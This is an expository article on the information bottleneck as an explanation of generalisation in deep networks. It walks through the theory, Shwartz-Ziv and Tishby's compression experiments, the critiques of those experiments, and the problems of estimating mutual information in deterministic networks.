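# The information bottleneck as an explanation of generalisation in deep networks

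## What does the information bottleneck ask of a representation?

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarising one variable so that the summary still predicts another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), with speech as one of their examples. A recording contains the words along with accent, pitch and background noise. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits and is enough for someone who only wants the words, but identifying the speaker requires a different summary. The method therefore needs a second variable, such as the words or the speaker's identity, to define what is relevant. The task is then to find the shortest summary that preserves the relevant information.

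Since 2015 researchers have also offered the bottleneck as an explanation of why deep neural networks work so well. A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers (its activations) from the list before it, and the last layer gives a prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on a set of examples. A network generalises if it also predicts well on examples outside that set, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its error on those examples and its error on the training set.

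### Why generalisation needs explaining

The best-known demonstration of the puzzle is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relationship between picture and label to learn. An Inception image-recognition network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it got 85.75% of the test images right. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

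Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when the learner picks from a limited set of functions. This guarantee does not cover a network that can fit any labelling. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that training does not confine the network to a simple set of functions either, because it would then have failed on the random labels. Ten years after that experiment, they still find the explanation incomplete. Many newer accounts hold that training favours networks that are simple in some sense, but lack a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity with good predictions. The information bottleneck offers one candidate for this notion of simplicity, which is how little a network's layers retain about the input.

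### Measuring information

The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It measures uncertainty in bits, and is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable with 8 equally likely values has 3 bits, because three good questions cut 8 possibilities to 4, then 2, then 1. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

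Mutual information is the entropy of X minus its conditional entropy given Y: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is symmetric in X and Y and is zero exactly when they are independent. A variable's mutual information with itself is its entropy.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], compares two probability distributions. It is the number of extra bits per message, on average, that a sender uses when the code is designed for q but the messages come from p. It is zero only when p and q are the same. The mutual information between X and Y is the divergence between their true joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

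By the data processing inequality, if C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). For example, processing a blurred photograph cannot add information about the scene beyond what survived the blur. Reversible operations, such as rescaling or reordering a layer's activations, leave every mutual information unchanged.

### Sufficient and minimal

Let X be the input, Y its label, and T a representation, which is anything computed from X, possibly with added randomness. The three form a Markov chain Y → X → T, since T depends on Y only through X. The data processing inequality then gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

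A representation T is sufficient when it reaches that ceiling, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). This is a weak requirement because T = X already meets it, by copying the information instead of extracting any, as Shwartz-Ziv (2022) observes in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. The second requirement is therefore minimality, which means choosing the sufficient representation with the smallest I(X;T). In effect, this sorts the inputs into as few groups as possible without losing any information about Y.

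Let X be one of the eight three-digit binary strings, all equally likely, and let Y be its first digit. Then H(X) is 3 bits and I(X;Y) is 1 bit. A representation T can copy X (3 bits), keep the first two digits (2 bits) or keep only the first digit (1 bit), and it is sufficient in each case. No sufficient T can keep less than 1 bit about X, because it must hold 1 bit about Y and cannot hold more information about Y than about X.

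The last two digits are a nuisance here because they change the input but carry no information about the label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that a sufficient representation holds at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. This bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits for the copy, which keeps both useless digits, and 0 for the first digit alone. A minimal sufficient representation therefore ignores irrelevant variation, which is much of the appeal of minimality for tasks like image recognition, where lighting and position often change while the object stays the same.

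The example also shows a limitation of mutual information. If Y were 1 on four arbitrarily chosen strings of the eight, instead of on the four that start with 1, every number above would stay the same, although the rule would be much harder to describe. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that mutual information alone does not distinguish a simple rule from a nearly random one. To address this, they made the label slightly noisy, with more noise near the boundary between the classes, so that the probabilities would reflect the geometry of the rule.

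### One trade-off, two conventions

Outside special families of distributions, an exact minimal sufficient representation that compresses the data usually doesn't exist. Tishby and his co-authors therefore relaxed the problem. They let T be random, and they let it lose some of the information about Y. In the form that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy use in their tutorial *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the task is to make I(X;T) as small as possible while I(T;Y) stays above a chosen threshold. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to fold it into a single objective with a multiplier, a Lagrangian. The 1999 version is to minimise

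I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

Here β is the price, in bits about X, that one is willing to pay for one bit about Y. At β = 0 prediction is worth nothing and every input collapses into a single point. As β grows, the representation becomes more detailed. Achille and Soatto write the objective differently, and minimise

H(Y|T) + β I(X;T).

Now β multiplies the other term, so a large β means heavy compression and a β near 0 gives the minimal sufficient representation. Since H(Y|T) = H(Y) − I(T;Y), and H(Y) doesn't depend on T, the two objectives agree when one β is the reciprocal of the other. This can cause confusion, because increasing β has opposite effects in different papers.

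For the eight strings the objectives come out as follows.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | 1999 form | Achille and Soatto's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 3 | 1 | 3 − β | 3β |
| First digit | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | β |
| Last two digits | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 2β |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the 1999 form, the first digit is optimal when β is above 1, and the constant is optimal when β is below 1. In the other form, the first digit is optimal when β is between 0 and 1. The copy is never optimal, however large the 1999 β becomes, because the extra detail has no bearing on Y. In the general solution, the probability of sending input x to group t is proportional to p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))), so inputs with similar label distributions have similar probabilities of being sent to each group. The four strings that start with 0 have the same label distribution, so their probabilities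 are identical.

The optimal representation switches between the first digit and the constant, with nothing in between. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that this happens whenever the input fully determines the label. Keeping exactly Y is then optimal for every β that rewards prediction at all. At the switching point, many representations tie, including one that equals Y some of the time and a fixed symbol otherwise. The input determines the label in most classification datasets, since each image appears once with one label. So for many of the tasks to which people apply the bottleneck, changing β mostly switches the optimum between a constant and Y instead of gradually adjusting how much the representation keeps.

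### The bottleneck inside a network

The proposal to apply all this to deep learning came from Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer only, so the network is a chain Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ, where Ŷ is the prediction. The data processing inequality applies at every step:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

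H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

If a layer loses information about the label, later layers cannot recover it. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that a good layer should keep as much of this information as possible and discard the rest of its input, and that one could judge each layer by how close it comes to the best possible trade-off between keeping information about the label and compressing the input.

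Tishby and Zaslavsky expected compression to help generalisation because it leaves a learner with fewer labels to find. A representation with I(X;T) bits sorts inputs into roughly 2^I(X;T) distinguishable cells, and the learner has to find out from examples which label goes with each cell. The copy of X has 8 cells, and it takes about 22 random examples on average to see each cell at least once. The first digit has 2 cells, which take 3 examples on average. Real images have vastly more possible inputs, so the saving could be much larger. Tishby and Zaslavsky relied on earlier results in which the error from a finite sample grows with the number of cells, regardless of how many different inputs there are, and concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization".

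The argument's weakness is that it assumes the cells are fixed before the labelling starts. In a network, training also determines the cells, using the same examples. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, cite a construction in which the map from input to representation memorises the training labels and still counts as compressed. How much a small I(X;T) can formally guarantee is therefore a separate question.

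It is also unclear why a network would compress. Classifiers normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that lowering this loss lowers an upper bound on H(Y|T), so ordinary training does encourage the prediction half of the bottleneck. But the loss has no term for I(X;T). This is the β = 0 case of Achille and Soatto's form, where the copy of X does as well as the first digit. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to expect the training methods of 2015 to reach the optimal trade-off. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported an experiment in which ordinary training seemed to compress the layers by itself.

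### Information about the input, information about the training set

If compression doesn't come from the loss, it has to come from the rest of the training procedure, where stochastic gradient descent (SGD), weight decay and dropout matter most. SGD uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which change in the weights would reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats with a new batch. Because each batch is only a sample, each step is the one the full training set would give plus some noise. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them towards zero. Dropout multiplies activations by random noise during training, usually by setting some of them to zero.

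Weight decay and dropout are standard remedies for overfitting, but experiments by Zhang and colleagues make it hard to give them the main credit for generalisation. An Inception network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 86.03% on test images with weight decay and 85.75% without it. On ImageNet, their network still fitted about 90% of random labels with such regularisers. They trained all these networks with SGD, which is one reason why so much of the later argument concerns its noise.

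All three act on a network during training, so we need to specify which information they are supposed to limit. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes the weights, which represent the training set, from the activations, which represent whatever input arrives next. I(X;T) measures how much a layer's activations T reveal about a fresh input X when the trained network is held fixed. I(W;D) measures how much the final weights W reveal about the training set D, where both D and the training process are treated as random. I(W;D) is zero if the weights are constant or pure noise, and at its maximum if they store the whole dataset.

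The information in a network's weights and the information in its activations can differ greatly. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Given the images, its weights determine every label. The labels are random choices among ten classes and contain about 166,000 bits in total, so I(W;D) is at least that large. Let T be the network's final decision, one class out of ten. Then I(X;T) is at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. By the measure on activations, this representation is highly compressed, yet the network's predictions on new images are no better than chance.

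Researchers have mostly studied the two quantities separately, and Yang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the two are aspects of one property or different phenomena with the same name.

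## What did Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby see when they tracked a network in training?

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and his doctoral supervisor Naftali Tishby, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wanted to compute I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer of a network at every stage of its training. Nobody can do this exactly for photographs, because nobody knows their probability distribution. So they chose a task small enough that they could list every possible input.

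### A task with 4,096 inputs

Each input is 12 binary numbers, which record whether each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere is on or off. The 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns are equally likely, so H(X) is 12 bits. The label is 0 or 1, and its probability doesn't change when the pattern is rotated. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and a representation that kept only the group would be sufficient for predicting the label. It would need at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so at least half of the information in the input is irrelevant to the label.

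The two labels are about equally common, and the rule is slightly noisy, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a tiny network, but their paper gives two versions of its layer widths. The text gives 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 units, while the caption to the main plot gives 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, counting the input and the output. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* reports 282 connections, which matches the caption (120 + 80 + 48 + 24 + 8 + 2). Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network with SGD on the cross-entropy loss, without weight decay or dropout. They repeated the training 50 times, each time with new random starting weights and a new random choice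 of training patterns.

To measure information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's activation fell into. T is the list of bin numbers for a layer. A network with fixed weights sends each input to one such list, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). If all 4,096 inputs give different lists, I(X;T) is 12 bits. If they fall into two equally common lists, it is 1 bit. Compression here therefore means that inputs that used to land in different bins now share them. The network does not use the bins, and critics later questioned what the binned values measure.

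The calculation covered all 4,096 patterns, including those outside the training set. I(T;Y) therefore measures how much information a layer carries about the true rule, which is close to a measure of generalisation.

### Two phases

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted the results in the information plane, which Tishby and Zaslavsky had proposed two years earlier with a hypothetical path drawn on it. The horizontal axis is I(X;T) and the vertical axis is I(T;Y). A layer that copies the input sits at the top right, and one that gives the same output for everything sits at the bottom left. The ideal representation is as far left as possible while staying at the top. During training, each layer traces a curve across this plane.

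Before training, the first hidden layer already held most of the information about the input and the label, since even random weights preserve a lot. Each later layer had lost more of it. Over the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), I(T;Y) rose in every layer, while I(X;T) rose or stayed roughly level. Then I(X;T) fell slowly for thousands of epochs, which took up most of the training time. The 50 networks behaved much alike, and their corresponding layers ended up at nearby points in the plane.

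The cross-entropy loss accounts for the rise in I(T;Y) but not for the fall in I(X;T), which was the surprise.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also varied the amount of training data, using 5%, 45% and 85% of the patterns, or about 205, 1,840 and 3,480 examples. Both phases appeared each time, but compression helped only when there was enough data. With 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) mostly kept rising while the layers compressed. With 5%, the layers lost information about both the input and the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this as overfitting, attributed it mainly to the compression phase, and said that stopping training early would avoid it. A likely reason is that 205 examples give little evidence about which differences between patterns affect the label, so the network merges patterns with different labels.

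Shwartz-Ziv's thesis also compares networks trained on 3% to 85% of the patterns. With more data, the deeper layers ended up with more information about the label. I(X;T) in the middle layers also rose, because more details of the input are useful when there are more examples. The better networks in this comparison kept more information about the input, so a low I(X;T) does not by itself identify the network that predicts best.

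### The proposed cause

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the cause in the gradient, the list of numbers that describes how fast the loss changes with each weight. Each batch gives a different gradient, and for each layer they compared the size of the average gradient with the spread of the gradients across batches. If four batches give 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 for some weight, the average is 1.0, the spread is small, and the weight moves steadily in one direction. If they give 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.5 instead, the average is close to zero, the spread is about 0.4, and the weight mostly moves back and forth.

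Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training passes from a phase they called drift to one they called diffusion. The change came at about epoch 350, around when I(X;T) started to fall.

1. Once the training error is small, the average gradient almost vanishes and the remaining updates are mostly noise.
2. The weights then wander at random, within the region where the training error stays small.
3. A random walk spreads out. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how the probabilities spread, and in the long run they settle into the distribution with the highest entropy that the limit on training error allows.
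4. Weights from this distribution also maximise H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer's activations.
5. Since H(X) is fixed at 12 bits, I(X;T) has to fall as H(X|T) rises.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed the step from the entropy of the weights to H(X|T). The entropy of the weights describes uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with, while H(X|T) describes uncertainty about the input to one network whose weights are already fixed. Saxe and colleagues see no general reason why raising one should raise the other. Suppose a layer has a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight w, and training leaves w anywhere between 1 and 100 at random. The entropy of w is large, but dividing the activation by whatever value w ends up with recovers the input exactly, so H(X|T) is zero.

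A later chapter of the thesis, written with Amichai Painsky and Tishby, replaces this link with another argument. It treats the accumulated random movement of the weights as noise added to the signal between two layers. The information that gets through is then at most a sum of terms ½ log(1 + A/λ), one for each direction in the layer, where A is the strength of the signal and λ the strength of the random movement. In directions that affect the loss, λ stays small, while in the others it keeps growing. With A = 1, a direction with λ = 0.1 can carry up to 1.7 bits, and one with λ = 10 less than 0.1 bits, so irrelevant directions end up carrying little information. But the weights stop moving when training ends. From then on the same input always gives the same activations, so the supposed noise is a fixed function of the previous layer and can still carry information about that layer.

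Experiments give some support for the link between diffusion and compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with different batch sizes and recorded when the gradient changed from drift to diffusion and when compression began. The two times rose together, roughly linearly. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if both events depended on when the training error levelled off, so the trend doesn't establish whether one causes the other.

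### Why more layers would help

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used the diffusion argument to claim that adding layers speeds up compression. The entropy of a diffusing cloud grows only with the logarithm of time, so the time needed to gain entropy grows exponentially with the amount gained. They therefore took the time for a layer to compress by ΔI to be roughly exp(ΔI). On this estimate, a single hidden layer doing all the compression would take exp(ΣΔI). In a stack, each layer starts from what the previous one has already compressed, so the total is only Σexp(ΔI).

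Suppose the network has to remove 6 nats. One layer needs e⁶, or about 403, units of time. Three layers that remove 2 nats each need 3e², or about 22, and six layers that remove 1 nat each need about 16. Twelve layers that remove half a nat each need about 20, so by this formula adding layers stops helping once each has about 1 nat to remove. The calculation assumes the disputed link between the entropy of the weights and H(X|T).

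In the experiments, extra layers did speed up training. Shwartz-Ziv reports that the number of iterations needed to reach 98% accuracy fell in proportion to K^(1/0.55), where K is the number of layers, so doubling the layers cut the time by a factor of about 3.5. This is a power law, much weaker than an exponential gain. The later chapter also predicts a power law, with a speed-up of K² or more, slightly above the fit. However, the key inequality in its derivation, as printed, points the wrong way, making one large compression faster than many small ones. Deeper networks may also reach 98% sooner just because they fit this rule more easily, so the timing alone doesn't show that compression is responsible.

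### How close the layers come to the bound

For a known task, one can calculate the most information about Y that a representation T can hold at each value of I(X;T). These maximums form a curve in the information plane that no layer can cross. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the trained layers lay on or very close to this curve.

They also inserted each layer's label distributions into the formula for the bottleneck's general solution and looked for the β that best reproduced how the layer sorted the inputs. This β matched the slope of the curve at the layer's position and decreased from layer to layer, as it should if later layers compress more.

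The match in β is stronger evidence than the layers' closeness to the curve, because it is fairly easy to be near the curve in this task. The input almost determines the label, so a representation that keeps only the likelier label for each input, about 1 bit, already holds at least 0.95 bits about Y. The curve can rise by only about 0.04 bits between there and the full 12 bits. Any layer that predicts well is therefore just below the bound, whether it keeps 2 bits of the input or 10.

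### The separate claims

People often summarise the theory by saying that deep networks generalise because SGD makes them compress. That summary combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

1. The binned values of I(X;T) capture a real property of the network, which other reasonable measurements would also find.
2. Training consists of a short fitting phase and a much longer compression phase.
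3. These phases occur in deep networks generally, beyond small tanh networks on one artificial task.
4. The randomness of SGD causes the compression.
5. Compression improves generalisation.
6. Trained layers end up on or near the information bottleneck bound.
7. Extra hidden layers help mainly by shortening the compression phase.

### Early reception

Tishby summarised the theory by saying that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". He presented it at a conference in Berlin in 2017, and AI researchers shared the video widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to Tishby that the talk had "a really original idea in it that may be the answer" to a major puzzle. Alex Alemi of Google Research, who was already applying the bottleneck to large networks, told Quanta Magazine that it could also help in designing new training objectives.

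Some researchers had doubts from the start. Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, pointed out that engineers stop training some very large networks early, so these networks have no long compression phase, yet they generalise well. Brenden Lake, a psychologist at New York University, noted that children can learn a new written character from a single example, without anything like a long period of compression. Tishby replied to Saxe that the very large networks differed from standard ones. By then he and Shwartz-Ziv had also trained a network with 330,000 connections on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and seen the same two phases with an even sharper transition. Tishby said this had completely convinced him that the phenomenon was general.

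Tishby made stronger claims over the following months. In a November lecture, Tishby (2017) announced a proof that compression of the input is "far more important for generalization than the dimension of the hypothesis class", the classical measure of how many functions a learner can choose from. By March 2018, in *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, he was calling deep networks "provably optimal universal learning machines".

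Adrian Colyer, who ran a popular blog about computer science papers, wrote in November 2017 that the work "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". Nine days later the blog covered the first version of the paper by Saxe and colleagues, then an anonymous conference submission, which disputed the work's main findings. The blog called this an important update.

Tishby, Zaslavsky and Schwartz-Ziv (2018) answered the objections in a set of lecture slides, *The Information Theory of Deep Learning*. They rejected the suggestion that compression comes from the shape of the tanh function. They accepted that "good generalization can be achieved without apparent layer compression", although Tishby and Zaslavsky had called compression necessary in 2015. They also agreed that their information values depend on assuming finite precision, but argued that this was not a problem because they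 used the values only to understand networks, not to train them.

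## How can information be measured in a network that adds no noise?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted activations into bins because the calculation gives nothing useful otherwise. In their network, the exact I(X;T) is 12 bits for every layer throughout training, for almost any weights, so every layer would stay at the same point on the information plane. When the input is continuous, the exact value is usually infinite.

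### Infinite or constant

Suppose that X is a real number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and that a unit computes T = tanh(X). No two inputs give the same output, so T determines X exactly. The first ten binary digits of X carry 10 bits of information, and the first thousand carry 1,000 bits. The digits never end, so I(X;T) is infinite.

Making a layer narrow does not make the information finite. The output of a unit that computes tanh(0.3X₁ + 0.8X₂) isn't enough to recover both inputs, but it determines their weighted sum exactly, and that sum carries infinitely many bits about them. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved more generally, in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, that if the input has a continuous distribution and the activation function is tanh, the similar sigmoid, or leaky ReLU, then I(X;T) is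 infinite in every layer for almost all weights. There are exceptions, such as weights that are all zero, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being one. Plain ReLU, the usual choice in practice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This can reduce a layer to a few distinct values, which makes I(X;T) finite. Leaky ReLU cannot do this because it scales negative numbers down instead of zeroing them.

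Researchers usually work with a finite set of n examples and treat each one as equally likely. Then I(X;T) equals its maximum, log₂ n, unless two examples produce exactly the same activations in every unit of the layer, which almost never happens with tanh. The result is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns and 13.3 bits for the 10,000 MNIST test images, whether the layer has three units or a thousand. I(T;Y) likewise stays at I(X;Y).

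Computers round numbers, so a real network has bins, but they are extremely fine. A 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, whereas the experiment used 30 bins. Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurement at full machine precision, and the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It dropped only in the last and narrowest layers, near the end of training, when the outputs of their tanh units were so close to −1 or 1 that different values were rounded to the same number.

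### What bins and assumed noise do

With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and covers every weighted sum above about 1.68. Two inputs with weighted sums of 2 and 20 therefore count as identical, although the next layer receives 0.964 for one and 1.000 for the other and can respond to the difference.

The measured information depends heavily on the width of the bins. In a review of the field, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) illustrates this with 512 examples from four equally common classes, each of which forms a cluster in a two-unit layer. If the bins are wider than the clusters but narrower than the gaps between them, the measured I(X;T) is 2 bits. Bins wide enough for one to hold all the examples give 0 bits, and bins narrow enough to separate every example give 9 bits, the maximum for 512 examples. Shrinking all the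 activations has the same effect as widening the bins.

The result depends on the choice of bins in real measurements too. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) remeasured Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with bins of several widths. With bins 0.0001 wide, the measured information in the hidden layers stayed at about 12 bits for almost all of training. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly along the weighted sum instead of the activation, which makes the bins much narrower near activations of −1 and 1. With the same tanh network and training, the compression disappeared from most layers.

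The other way to get a finite number is to assume that the activations carry random noise. Take a unit with no activation function, T = wX + Z, where the input X and the noise Z are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe v). The variance of T is w² + 1. For someone who knows X, only the noise is still uncertain, and its variance is 1. Subtracting the two entropies gives

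I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²).

The information is 0.5 bits at w = 1 and 3.33 bits at w = 10. If the noise has standard deviation σ, w²/σ² replaces w² in the formula. At w = 1, the information is then 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01 and 13.3 bits for σ = 0.0001. It grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, so the infinity problem returns.

Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a second weight, v. With w = 10 and v = 1, the network computes 10X. Dividing w by 10 and multiplying v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. The two networks make the same predictions and so generalise equally well, but the measured information in the hidden unit falls from 3.33 bits to 0.5. Saxe and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to show that the measured information is not a property of the function the network computes. Rescaling also works for ReLU networks, because multiplying a ReLU unit's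 input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

The discrepancy arises because the noise exists only in the calculation. If the network really added Z to the hidden unit, the first version would output 10X + Z and the second 10X + 10Z, and the second would predict worse. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore built networks that add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during training and afterwards. In these networks I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. To test whether such networks resemble ordinary ones, they trained four-layer networks to recognise MNIST digits. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the average number of errors only from 50 to 51, but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to 2,200.

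Under the data processing inequality, later layers cannot hold more information about the input than earlier ones. Measured values can also violate this rule when the noise or bins exist only in the analysis, because the inequality applies to the activations, while the measurement bins each layer separately. Geiger describes an experiment by Schiemer and Ye in which a layer of 12 units came after a layer of 2 units. Throughout training, the later layer appeared to hold more information about the input, because the examples could spread over far more combinations of bins with 12 units than with 2.

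### The bottleneck as an objective

Amjad and Geiger asked whether one could train a deterministic network by minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) directly. With a continuous input, the objective is infinite for almost all weights, so it can't be used to choose between them. With a finite data set, it is piecewise constant and changes only when two examples that had different activations come to have identical ones, or the reverse. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it.

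They also found that, even if the values were finite and easy to compute, the objective would not measure how easily the classes can be separated. Suppose a network has one output unit and four equally likely inputs, two from each class. It gives 0.1 and 0.2 for the first class and 0.8 and 0.9 for the second. Another network gives 0.1 and 0.8 for the first class and 0.2 and 0.9 for the second. Each output holds 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the two networks get the same score, but a threshold at 0.5 separates the classes only in the first one. The score also doesn't depend on what the network does with inputs that never occur in the data, so a network whose output jumps when an image is slightly distorted can score as well as a stable one. Amjad and Geiger concluded that the objective probably cannot measure generalisation either.

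Amjad and Geiger suggested adding noise inside the network, making the final decision rule part of the objective, or replacing the objective with a better-behaved one. Others had already reported good results from training networks with bottleneck objectives, which Amjad and Geiger attributed to changes of this kind.

Kolchinsky and colleagues studied difficulties that arise even when the information is finite. When the input determines the label, changing β only switches the optimal T between a constant and a copy of Y. To reach the optimal trade-offs in between, where I(T;Y) equals I(X;T), they proposed squaring the compression term. If both quantities equal r, the objective I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)² becomes r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β), so each β gives a different trade-off.

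They tried both versions on MNIST, using a network with a noisy two-unit layer. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: one with no compression (about 8 nats), one that kept just the digit's identity (about 2.3 nats), and one that kept nothing. With the squared version, the digits fell into 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 cluster as β increased.

However, the clusters were not very meaningful. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. By the bottleneck's measure, a compressed representation of photographs that merges border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots, as one might hope, is no better than a random mixture of Y and a fixed symbol.

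If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer must hold all H(Y) bits of information about the training labels, and by the data processing inequality, so must every earlier layer. The layers can then differ in how much they compress the input, but not in how much information they hold about the labels. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described later layers as giving up some of that information in return for more compression. Their labels were slightly noisy, which makes a trade-off possible, but Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that it is small when the input almost determines the label.

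### Five kinds of estimator

Researchers have used five main kinds of estimator to get finite values for networks.

| Estimator | How it works | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Counts how many examples share each combination of bins | A bin width |
| Kernel density | Adds imaginary Gaussian noise and uses the distances between examples to see how much they overlap | The amount of noise |
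| Nearest neighbour | Infers the entropy of T from each example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour | Examples are spread evenly over such short distances |
| Neural | Trains a second network to push up a lower bound on the information | The second network is flexible enough and the sample large enough |
| Matrix-based Rényi | Computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between examples | A similarity function and its width |

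All five methods have trouble with practical networks, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of units. With binning, even two bins per unit give a layer of 128 units about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, so almost every example gets one to itself. Goldfeld and colleagues saw this in their MNIST network, where the binned estimate for every layer stayed at about 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, throughout training.

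The kernel method depends on distances between examples, which grow with the number of units. Suppose two examples differ by 0.1 in every unit and the assumed noise variance is 0.1, the value Saxe and colleagues used. The method measures their overlap by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ² is the noise variance. The overlap is 0.37 in a layer of 20 units but about 10⁻²² in a layer of 1,000, so the method treats the examples as completely distinct in the larger layer even though the difference per unit is the same. Saxe and colleagues kept the upper hidden layers of their MNIST network to 20 units to help the estimate.

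The kernel method can also underestimate information. Geiger cites a study in which Fang and colleagues estimated I(T;Y) at about 1 bit for the last layer of an MNIST network that was 96.93% accurate. A layer needs at least 3 bits about the label to reach that accuracy on ten equally common classes. Geiger suspects that the assumed noise was too large.

Nearest-neighbour estimates are sensitive to scale, since halving every activation lowers the estimated entropy by one bit per unit. In wide layers the nearest neighbour is also far away, so it becomes unrealistic to assume an even spread. This method estimates I(X;T) only up to an unknown constant, so at best it can show whether the information rises or falls.

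Sample size limits how much information neural estimators can reliably measure. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proved that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for any distribution cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the sample size. Equivalently, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states, the sample has to grow exponentially with the information. With 60,000 examples the limit is about 11 nats, and establishing a lower bound of 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ examples.

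The matrix-based method avoids estimating a probability distribution, but it computes a different quantity from Shannon's mutual information. The entropy is zero when all the examples are alike, because the matrix then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and log₂ n when all n examples are unlike one another, because the n eigenvalues are then equal. With a fixed kernel width, wide layers push the entropy towards log₂ n, for the same reason as in the kernel method.

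Knowing the noise distribution makes information easier to estimate, but estimation is still difficult. Goldfeld and colleagues designed an estimator for their noisy networks that uses this distribution, and proved a bound on its error. The bound grows exponentially with the width of the layer, and no good estimator can avoid that growth. For one of their small networks, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the results.

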